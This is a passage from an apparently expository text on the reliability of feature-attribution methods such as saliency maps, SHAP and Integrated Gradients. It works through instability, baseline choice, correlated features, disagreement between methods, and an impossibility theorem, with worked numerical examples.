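Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, so that $w$ has length 1. If each pixel value randomly rises or falls by 0.01, most of the effects cancel and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about 0.01 in magnitude. If every pixel value rises by 0.01, $w \cdot \delta$ is 1. This helps explain why designed changes had more effect than noise, and why larger images were easier to disturb.

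In this simple model, anything that changes the gradient also changes the score, because both depend on $w \cdot x$. In deeper networks, one can change without the other. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the prediction score fastest and the direction that changes the attribution fastest. They describe these directions as orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so a small step that strongly affects the attribution can have little effect on the score. However, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually lie within a degree or two of a right angle. The result therefore suggests that the two kinds of sensitivity are unrelated, but not that networks have a special tendency to make the directions orthogonal.

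### The same picture in a different code

An attribution map can also change when the picture stays the same and only the numbers that encode it differ. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. For example, if every input to the model $2x$ is raised by 10, the adjusted model is $2x - 20$. The first model at $x = 3$ and the second at $x = 13$ both output 6 and have a gradient of 2, but input times gradient is 6 for the first and 26 for the second.

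Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST digits. One network received images in which black was 0 and white was 1, while the other received the same images with black as −1 and white as 0. The networks had the same weights and differed only in their first-layer biases, which were adjusted so that both gave identical outputs for every digit. Their gradient and guided backpropagation maps were also identical, but their input-times-gradient maps differed.

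For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the baseline. A baseline of zero is black in one encoding and white in the other, and the maps differed. When the baseline was the darkest value in the data, it was black in both encodings, and the maps agreed. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, every baseline they tried failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

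These failures come from the rule for choosing the baseline. Integrated Gradients uses only the difference between the input and the baseline and the gradients on the line between them. Adding any shift to both the image and the baseline therefore leaves the map unchanged. In the one-variable example, the attribution of 26 satisfies completeness, because the second model outputs −20 at its baseline of 0 and 6 at its input. But 0 in the second encoding corresponds to −10 in the first, so the two attributions compare the input with different baselines. A baseline should therefore be specified by what it depicts, such as a black image, and not only by a number. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to a standard scale, but warn that this does not protect against every transformation.

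### Noise, real neighbours and paraphrases

Maps can also vary without anyone trying to change them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured instability by the largest change in an explanation $\phi$ relative to the change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

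Most of their results come from a search for the worst neighbour. In one, an altered copy of a dog photograph changed the network's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked remarkably different. These results have the same limitation as the designed changes in the ImageNet experiment.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit three times, without searching for a harmful change. The network's probability for its chosen class barely moved, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. This test used only one digit, but their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), also reports visible changes after minimal noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also looked for instability by comparing close neighbours among about 600 real records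 in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The pair they present had the greatest change in explanation relative to the distance between its records, so it does not show what is typical.

For text, a paraphrase is the natural counterpart of a small change. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) present a method for finding which of the user's turns and phrases in a conversation led to an unsafe reply from a language model. They obtained labels for training and testing by replacing a passage with neutral text, replaying the conversation and checking whether the replies became safer. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of flagged turns that are correct with the share of correct turns that are flagged, with 100 as a perfect score.

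When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user's turns, turn-level F1 fell 15 points, from 61.9 to 46.9 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 8.9 to 21.5). The rankings of the turns before and after paraphrasing had an average correlation of only 0.42. F1 for individual phrases fell much less, from 91.4 to 88.0, but this does little to show that phrase-level attributions are stable. In another part of the evaluation, 82.4% of the scored characters counted as evidence, and at that rate highlighting everything would give an F1 of about 90.

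The method is a separate network trained to predict where the evidence lies, so its turn-level F1 may have dropped because it handled the new wording poorly, even if the language model still relied on the same turns. Subramanian and colleagues also kept the original replies and evidence labels. If a paraphrase changed which turn influenced the language model, the method could have been marked wrong for a correct prediction. Repeating the replacement experiments on the paraphrased conversations would show whether the influential turns had changed.

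In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words with dictionary synonyms at a probability of 20% and calculated the average cosine similarity between SHAP values. For BERT on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review texts, the similarity fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 (p = 0.021). It also fell for two other models and on a second dataset.

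These numbers are hard to interpret because the score compares different texts that have the same label, not each text with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews may contain entirely different words, so even a perfectly stable method could get a low score. The experiment shows that explanations within a class became slightly less alike after the synonym substitution. A direct test of stability would match each word in a review with its replacement and compare their SHAP values.

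### Telling an unstable method from an uneven function

A change in the map may come from the method or from the model. Ghorbani and colleagues trace their results to the model. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and the maps differ because the sensitivity differs.

The ripple function shows how to check this. At $x_1 = 0$, raising $x_1$ by 0.00001 raises the output by about 0.001, as the gradient of 100 predicts. At $x_1 = 0.000314$, the same step lowers the output by about 0.001, as the gradient of −100 predicts. Both predictions are correct, so the method accurately describes an uneven function. If an attribution predicts a change that does not occur at the scale it is supposed to describe, either the method is at fault or the user has misread what it measures.

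The type of model also helps to identify why explanations differ. For the COMPAS data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a smooth S-shaped curve. Its gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so an abrupt change in the relative importance of features between close neighbours is unlikely to come from the model. For most of their other tabular data they used random forests, which average many decision trees. The output of a forest changes in steps, so different explanations may well be correct for two neighbours on either side of a step. LIME also generates its variants at random, so it can give different explanations of the same input. Running it again on the unchanged input shows how much of the variation comes from sampling.

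*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) describes three scores from Agarwal and colleagues, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the network's internal activations or in its output. The comparison with activations is useful because two images that the network processes very differently may need different maps even if it gives them the same label. The comparison with the output can mislead. In the ripple example, the gradient reverses while the output does not change, so the ratio is infinite even though the gradient is correct at both points.

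Tan's related score in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* has the same difficulty. Tan hides random parts of an image thousands of times, records which parts most affect the prediction and which most affect the explanation, and calculates the correlation between the two. For a photograph of a deer, the prediction was most sensitive to the head and the front of the body, while gradient maps were also sensitive to some of the background. This mismatch is a reason to examine the gradient map more closely, but not proof of an error, because a network's gradient can depend on a region that has little effect on its output.

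How much instability is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a developer debugging a model may want to see every influence on an output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the model itself. Such an explanation must leave out some of what the model does.

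### What smoothing and robust training change

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, is the simplest remedy. For the ripple function, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gradient for $x_1$ is

$$100\, e^{-(10{,}000\,\sigma)^2/2} \cos(10{,}000\,x_1).$$

With $\sigma = 0.0001$, the smoothed gradient still reverses, from about 61 to −61. With $\sigma = 0.001$, it is practically zero at both points, and the attribution is (0, 1) everywhere. This attribution describes the function well for steps much larger than the ripple, but badly for smaller steps. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0084. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.01, which is nearly right, but the gradient smoothed with $\sigma = 0.001$ predicts no change.

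The trade-off is general. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) bounds how fast explanations from SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous inputs can change with the input. The bound is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by $\sigma$. Other methods also have proven bounds, and the one in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) also loosens as the model gets steeper. A steep model therefore needs more noise to give stable maps, and more noise makes the smoothed function less like the deployed one. Smoothing also doesn't solve the encoding problem. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad applied to input times gradient still gave different maps after they shifted the inputs.

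Robust training changes the model instead of the explanation. Its usual purpose is to stop small changes to an image from altering the predicted class. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, investigated why the gradient maps of such networks look clearer. They defined robustness as the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network classifies differently, and the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient of its class score $\Psi$ as

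$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\lvert x \cdot \nabla \Psi(x) \rvert}{\lVert \nabla \Psi(x) \rVert}.$$

For a linear two-class model with no constant term, robustness equals the alignment between the gradient and the image, so a more robust model necessarily has a gradient that looks more like the image. Etmann and colleagues tested this relationship in a series of neural networks trained with increasing penalties on the size of the gradient of the training loss. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off.

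This does not show that robust training makes maps stable, because alignment compares a map with its own image, not with the map of a neighbouring image. A map can also resemble the image without explaining the choice of class, as guided backpropagation has shown. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On MNIST, for example, black pixels have the value 0 and add nothing to $x \cdot \nabla\Psi(x)$, even when the absence of a stroke there distinguishes one digit from another.

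Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) tested the opposite direction in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that matched the clearer maps of an already robust network, which made the networks harder to fool. They report that this worked better than a standard penalty on gradient size. Clear gradients and robust predictions therefore seem connected in both directions, but neither guarantees that the gradient stays the same from one image to the next.

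Penalising the size of the gradient does not necessarily make its direction more stable. If the ripple in $f$ were a hundredth as high, the gradient for $x_1$ would fall from ±100 to ±1, but it would still change sign over the same distance. Training would also have to limit curvature, or penalise unstable explanations directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalised unstable explanations in their self-explaining networks, which produce an explanation as part of each prediction. They found these explanations consistently more stable than those from the post-hoc methods they tested.

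Both kinds of training produce a new model, so neither can explain a model that is already in use. They may also reduce accuracy, which Etmann and colleagues note is true of all known defences against small adversarial changes.

### Stable maps that are wrong

A program that outputs the same heatmap for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Guided backpropagation came close to this on the altered panda, since its map hardly changed when the network's label did. That map would have scored well on a stability metric that ignores the network's output.

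A map can also be stable and faithful while the model fails on new data. For example, a linear model that relies on the patient ID has the same gradient for every patient, so changing a record never changes the attribution, which correctly shows the reliance on the ID. Conversely, the ripple function's gradient is extremely unstable, but the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, so if $x_2$ predicts the right answer at a new hospital, the function will predict it almost as well.

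## Correlated features and equally accurate models

When two features carry the same information, training can produce models that use different features and are equally accurate. Suppose that a hospital takes every patient's temperature with two thermometers, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings in degrees above the average. In the training data the thermometers always agree, so $x_1 = x_2$, and both have mean 0. If the model has to predict a risk score equal to twice the patient's temperature on this scale, three models fit perfectly:

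$$f_A = 2x_1, \qquad f_B = 2x_2, \qquad f_C = x_1 + x_2.$$

For a patient one degree above average, the input is (1, 1) and all three models output 2. Suppose the second thermometer then breaks and always shows the average. The same patient's input becomes (1, 0), and the models output 2, 0 and 1, so only $f_A$ is still right. If the first thermometer had instead wrongly shown 1 for a patient with an average temperature, the input would also have been (1, 0), but $f_B$ would have been right. Accuracy tests on data from before the fault cannot distinguish the three models.

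### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Whether SHAP can tell them apart depends on how it fills in missing features. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, is Lundberg and Lee's approximation, which draws the missing values from the whole dataset. For $f_A$ at (1, 1), the value function is

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 2, \quad v(\{2\}) = \mathbb{E}[2X_1] = 0, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 2.$$

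Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(2-0) + (2-0)] = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0-0) + (2-2)] = 0.$$

For any linear model, marginal SHAP gives feature $i$ its weight times its difference from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The attributions are therefore (0, 2) for $f_B$ and (1, 1) for $f_C$.

Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, averages the model's output only over cases that share the known values. Every patient in the training data with $x_1 = 1$ also has $x_2 = 1$, so $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ all equal 2. Each feature then gets

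$$\phi_i = \tfrac12[(2-0) + (2-2)] = 1.$$

The calculation is the same for all three models, because it uses their outputs only where $x_1 = x_2$, and there they agree.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) | Conditional SHAP at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $2x_2$ | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

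Conditional SHAP values therefore don't show the difference that determines how each model behaves when the thermometer is broken. Nonlinear models that agree on every input that can occur in training also get the same conditional SHAP values on those inputs. At (1, 0) the conditional SHAP values do differ, with (2, 0) for $f_A$ and (1, −1) for $f_B$, but the models' outputs already differ there.

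Marginal SHAP can distinguish the models in advance because it runs them on feature combinations that never occurred, such as (1, −0.5). This is harmless in a linear model. In a flexible model, training barely constrains the output on such inputs, so the attribution may partly reflect arbitrary behaviour. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots this problem for two correlated features, where many of the points used to compute marginal SHAP lie well outside the training data.

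With weaker correlation, conditional SHAP gives an unused feature less credit, but not zero. If the two readings follow a joint normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, conditional SHAP for $f_A$ at (1, 1) is $(2 - \rho,\ \rho)$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), and marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features the model did use.

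Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal SHAP for almost all uses, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional SHAP for risk management because the marginal version depends on implausible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that credit for an unused feature can help expose a proxy. For example, a lender's model might leave out race but use an address that largely reveals it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that marginal SHAP can help with debugging by showing whether a model depends on BMI or on weight.

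Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". In one test, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model marginal SHAP measures exactly the effect of setting one feature to its average.

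Marginal SHAP is the appropriate choice for predicting what a model will do when correlated features stop varying together, because this is a question about the model. For $f_A$, it correctly shows that the model depends entirely on the first thermometer, but it doesn't show which thermometer will break.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Random choices during training can decide whether a developer ends up with $f_A$ or $f_B$. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, claim that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

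- **Faithful:** if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a given model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions, which concerns their sum.

Attribution here means a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, there is a model that gives the first a larger attribution and another that gives the second a larger attribution. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. With marginal SHAP, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are two such models. A complete ranking must put one thermometer above the other, say $x_1$ above $x_2$. If the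 ranking is stable, the same order applies to $f_B$. But $x_2$ has the larger attribution in $f_B$, so the ranking is not faithful to $f_B$.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. If two models order the features differently, no single order can match both. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on complete and linear methods, the result concerns a set of models and would hold even if every attribution were perfect.

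The practical importance of such pairs depends on how often training produces them. Caraker and colleagues argue that training can always produce them if the procedure is random and treats the correlated features symmetrically. Their argument relies on exact ties having probability zero, a step they describe as informal. It does not apply to a procedure that always produces the same model. When they ran XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, without random subsampling, 50 different seeds gave identical rankings.

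Conditional SHAP avoids the contradiction in the thermometer example only because it gives the two features equal attributions in every model. If the correlation is 0.9 instead of 1, the attributions are (1.1, 0.9) for $f_A$ and (0.9, 1.1) for $f_B$, so the order again depends on the model. Caraker and colleagues extend their theorem to conditional SHAP for features with equal causal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiments on this point are weak evidence because they used a software option that they acknowledge does not compute conditional SHAP exactly.

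They also estimate how unequal the attributions of two equally useful features become within a single model:

- Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. The feature used first takes most of the shared information and leaves less for the other. The predicted ratio of their attributions is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95. In their simulations the trees split on the leading feature only 1.3 to 2.6 times as often as on the others, depending on tree depth. A correction fitted to trees with a single split, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ about 0.6, comes much closer for those trees.
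- The Lasso, a linear regression that pushes many weights to zero, is said to keep one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest, which makes the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. This is too strong. If the target is $x_1 + x_2$, both features have the same variance and their correlation is below 1, then with unlimited data the Lasso has a single solution, which gives both features the same weight.
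- In a random forest, the trees are trained independently, so the accidents of each tree average out. The ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees $T$ grows, with a deviation of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The preprint contains no experiments on the Lasso or random forest ratios. It uses Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, to check 305 theorems and lemmas derived from 16 axioms. Lean cannot verify that real training procedures meet a proof's assumptions. The central theorem needs none of the axioms, only the Rashomon property. The boosted-tree ratio relies on axioms about how often trees split on each feature, and the simulations suggest that real trees satisfy them only roughly. The random forest result is informal, and its Lean file contains only documentation.

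Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset and found that feature rankings changed between models. Two measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important than the other. Part of the instability came from using different patients for each run. With the training and test data fixed, the share of unstable feature pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

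In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features whose order of importance differed in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. The survey counted any correlated pair, however unimportant, although the preprint's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature. In real data on 32,581 loans, three pairs of features were correlated and none had an unstable order. In a simulation with five correlated income features, however, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection from at least one of 25 retrained models.

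The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over many retrained models and report ties where the order is uncertain. The average for $f_A$ and $f_B$ is (1, 1), which fairly describes the training procedure but not either model. A hospital using $f_A$ would learn from this average that the choice of thermometer was arbitrary, which is useful, but not that $f_A$ would fail completely if the first thermometer broke. To predict that failure, it needs the attribution for $f_A$ itself.

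### When methods disagree about one model

Attributions can also conflict when the model stays fixed. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods and 21 said they often saw them disagree. Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. They used six measures of agreement, including whether two methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs.

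For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. That is a strict test, and the gradient and input-times-gradient methods still shared 61% of their top words when order was ignored. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These correlations are not directly comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large patches and the gradient methods ranked individual pixels.

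Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as they did for $x_1x_2^2$. On the COMPAS data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and input times gradient disagreed strongly. For example, for the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 4), the gradient is (2, 1), so $x_1$ ranks first, but input times gradient is (2, 4), so $x_2$ ranks first.

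How people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. About a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one were general beliefs about a method, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Like judging saliency maps by eye, choosing by intuition makes people less likely to accept an explanation that reveals a shortcut. The widely quoted finding that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or have no way to resolve disagreements comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb and five had no method.

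Attribution methods may also favour certain words or positions in a text. To test this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. They used ten random seeds for each model and applied six attribution methods. Because the labels were random, the top-rated token should have been equally likely to appear at any position across many examples.

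The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in most cases. For BERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the distance between the positions it selected and an even spread was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for Integrated Gradients. Kamp and colleagues also trained the models to recognise causal statements, which they did with an F1 above 0.98, and presented the same three sentences in every order. For BERT, the top-rated word was slightly more often in the last sentence, especially when the text contained no causal statement.

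The methods differed on the same trained models, so the models alone cannot explain all the preferences. But a model that has learned nothing useful may still be more sensitive to some positions than others, and a faithful gradient would reflect that. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gradient's preference comes from the method rather than the model. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased, and they cautiously suggest that outlying explanations may be less reliable. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from them will also be furthest from an even spread.

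Agreement between explanation methods also does not prove that a model will generalise well. For $f_A$ at (1, 1), the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and marginal SHAP all give (2, 0), regardless of which thermometer later breaks.

### From the model to the phenomenon

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that conclusions about the phenomenon are not justified even when the explanation is faithful and the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes. Neither property shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so improving either one cannot supply that evidence.

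In one example, ill patients lie differently from healthy ones during scans at every hospital available for testing. One model detects the disease and another detects the posture. The two models make identical predictions on all available data, so their validation results are identical too. Testing at another hospital helps only if the link between illness and posture does not hold there. To tell the models apart, researchers need a scan of an ill patient lying the way healthy patients do. They would have to create one by editing an image, or find a ward that positions all patients the same way. Both require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the model does not provide.

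A faithful explanation could still help here, because it would highlight posture for one model and signs of disease for the other. As Oh and Jin say, recognising a suspect feature takes outside knowledge, whether the feature is posture or the patient ID.

Oh and Jin's argument also applies to a model that is right on every possible input. A computer can square a whole number by multiplying it by itself or by adding up odd numbers, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A perfectly faithful account of the second program would describe the additions, but would not be evidence that a natural process with the same outputs works by addition. This possible difference in mechanism does not matter for generalisation, since both programs are always right. They accept that reliable tracking is enough to justify trust in predictions, and dispute only claims about causes and mechanisms.

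One objection is that researchers can build known causal structure into a model, so that a faithful explanation has to reflect it. Oh and Jin reply that such an explanation only repeats the researchers' own assumptions about that structure. The model can still work differently from the phenomenon at a finer level of detail than the researchers specified.

A more modest defence is that explanations can suggest hypotheses for others to test. Oh and Jin accept this use if existing theory, evidence from better understood systems or a direct test supports the hypothesis. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how this can help. They used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes using two versions of SHAP. Both rankings identified more of the 40 genes than a random order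 would.

Conditional SHAP did better than marginal SHAP. The Lasso may keep only one gene from a correlated group, and not necessarily one that affects the response. Conditional SHAP shares credit among the correlated genes, so a gene that the model dropped can still rank highly. This sharing hid the difference between the thermometer models, but it is useful here because the aim is to find promising genes, not to describe one model. The simulated response was a simple sum of gene activities plus noise, the form that a Lasso model fits best, so real biology would be a harder test. A laboratory could use such a ranking to decide which genes to alter first, but only the experiments could show which ones affect the response.

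## A proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

An attribution may fail to answer a question as basic as whether a slightly higher temperature would raise a patient's risk score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many kinds of model, including neural networks, no rule for reading SHAP or Integrated Gradients attributions can guarantee better answers to such questions than a coin toss.

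### A question with two possible answers

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose the model's output either rises or falls near a given input as one feature increases. The reader has to decide which it does from the attributions alone, without seeing the model. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the reader answers "rises" given attributions $\phi$. The rule $h$ can be anything, from checking whether the feature's attribution is positive to asking an expert.

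The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer among models whose output rises. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models whose output falls. If $\mathcal{F}_1$ and $\mathcal{F}_0$ are these two sets of models and $\Phi(f)$ stands for the attributions of model $f$, then

$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr].$$

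A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A reader who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule can beat this trade-off:

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

The result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, and linearity means that when two models are added together, their attributions add too. Suppose that a model is a sum of functions $g_j$ of one feature each. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients then both give feature $j$

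$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X'_j)],$$

where $X'$ is a random draw from the baseline.

The proof also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and that the class of models is rich enough for a model to change outside that neighbourhood while staying the same inside it. Neural networks easily meet the second requirement.

The theorem is about how little a reader can safely infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

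### Opposite models with the same attribution

A model with a single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, let the input be $x = 1$, and split the baseline equally between −0.8 and 0.8. The output at the input is 0. At the two baseline points it is 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution:

$$\phi = 0 - 0.64 = -0.64.$$

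The slope of $f$ at 1 is $2x - 1 = +1$, so increasing the feature raises the output. At $x = 1.1$, for example, the output is 0.11. A reader would be wrong to take the negative attribution to mean that a higher value would lower the output. The attribution is still correct, since the output at 1 is 0.64 below the baseline average.

The reader might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid the mistake. To see why none can, consider the function

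$$b(x) = \max(0,\ 0.9 - x),$$

which a neural network can compute with a single ReLU unit. It is 0 for every $x$ above 0.9, so adding a multiple of it to a model changes nothing near the input. On the baseline it takes the values 1.7 and 0.1, which average 0.9. Adding $c\,b(x)$ therefore changes the attribution by $-0.9c$, and a suitable $c$ produces any attribution at all.

Now take a model with the opposite slope, $x - x^2$, whose attribution is +0.64. Adding $1.42\,b(x)$ lowers this to −0.64 and gives

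$$g(x) = x - x^2 + 1.42\,\max(0,\ 0.9 - x).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at $x = 1$ and have an attribution of −0.64, but the output of $f$ rises there and the output of $g$ falls. Any rule based only on these values must return "rises" with the same probability $p$ for both functions, so it is correct for $f$ with probability $p$ and for $g$ with probability $1 - p$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which proves the theorem.

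The same construction works for several features, with one such term added for each. Because the methods are linear, each term changes only its own feature's attribution, so a model with any given behaviour near the input can have any list of attributions. Knowing the model's output at the input would not help the reader either, as $f$ and $g$ show.

The argument also applies to other local questions. Someone looking for a shortcut may want to know whether a small change in a feature changes the output at all. The function $b$ is flat around $x = 1$, but its attribution there is −0.9. At the same point, $x^2 - x - 0.71\,b(x)$ has an attribution of 0 and a slope of 1. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't prove that the feature is harmless, nor does a large attribution prove that a small change in the feature would matter.

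### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem is about the worst case, so it leaves open how often a reader would go wrong in practice. For the family of models $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the answer is easy to calculate. With the input and baseline from the example, the attribution and slope are

$$\phi = 0.36a - 1, \qquad f'(1) = 2a - 1.$$

They have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time, so the sign of the attribution gives the right answer 69% of the time. But the attribution is positive for only 0.3% of these models. Going by its sign is therefore almost the same as always answering "falls", which would also be right 69% of the time.

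The error rate depends heavily on the baseline, even when the models' behaviour near $x = 1$ stays the same. If the baseline is the single point 0, the sign is wrong for 15% of the models, which is clearly better than always answering "falls". If the baseline is split equally between −2 and 2, the sign is wrong for 68%, and a reader would be right more often by assuming the opposite.

A reader who knew the family could do much better by using the attribution's value instead of only its sign. With the baseline at ±0.8, an attribution of −0.64 means that $0.36a - 1 = -0.64$, so $a = 1$ and the slope is exactly 1. The model $g$ has the same attribution but is outside the family. What the reader can infer therefore depends on which other models were possible, and the theorem assumes a great many possible models.

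### Experiments on trained networks

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, since nobody trains them to give misleading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with two tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding a change that would give someone a better outcome. For example, an applicant whose loan score is too low might ask whether a higher income would raise it. The second was identifying spurious features by judging whether the network's output depended on a given feature.

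SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed close to chance, while plain gradients and LIME did better on some of the tasks. All the methods performed near chance on images.

These results suggest that the problem the theorem identifies is not limited to specially built functions like $g$. They also show that the theorem does not account for every failure, since it does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete but did no better on images. A plausible reason is that the gradients of image classifiers change quickly from one point to the next, as Ghorbani and colleagues found, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the effect of a noticeable change.

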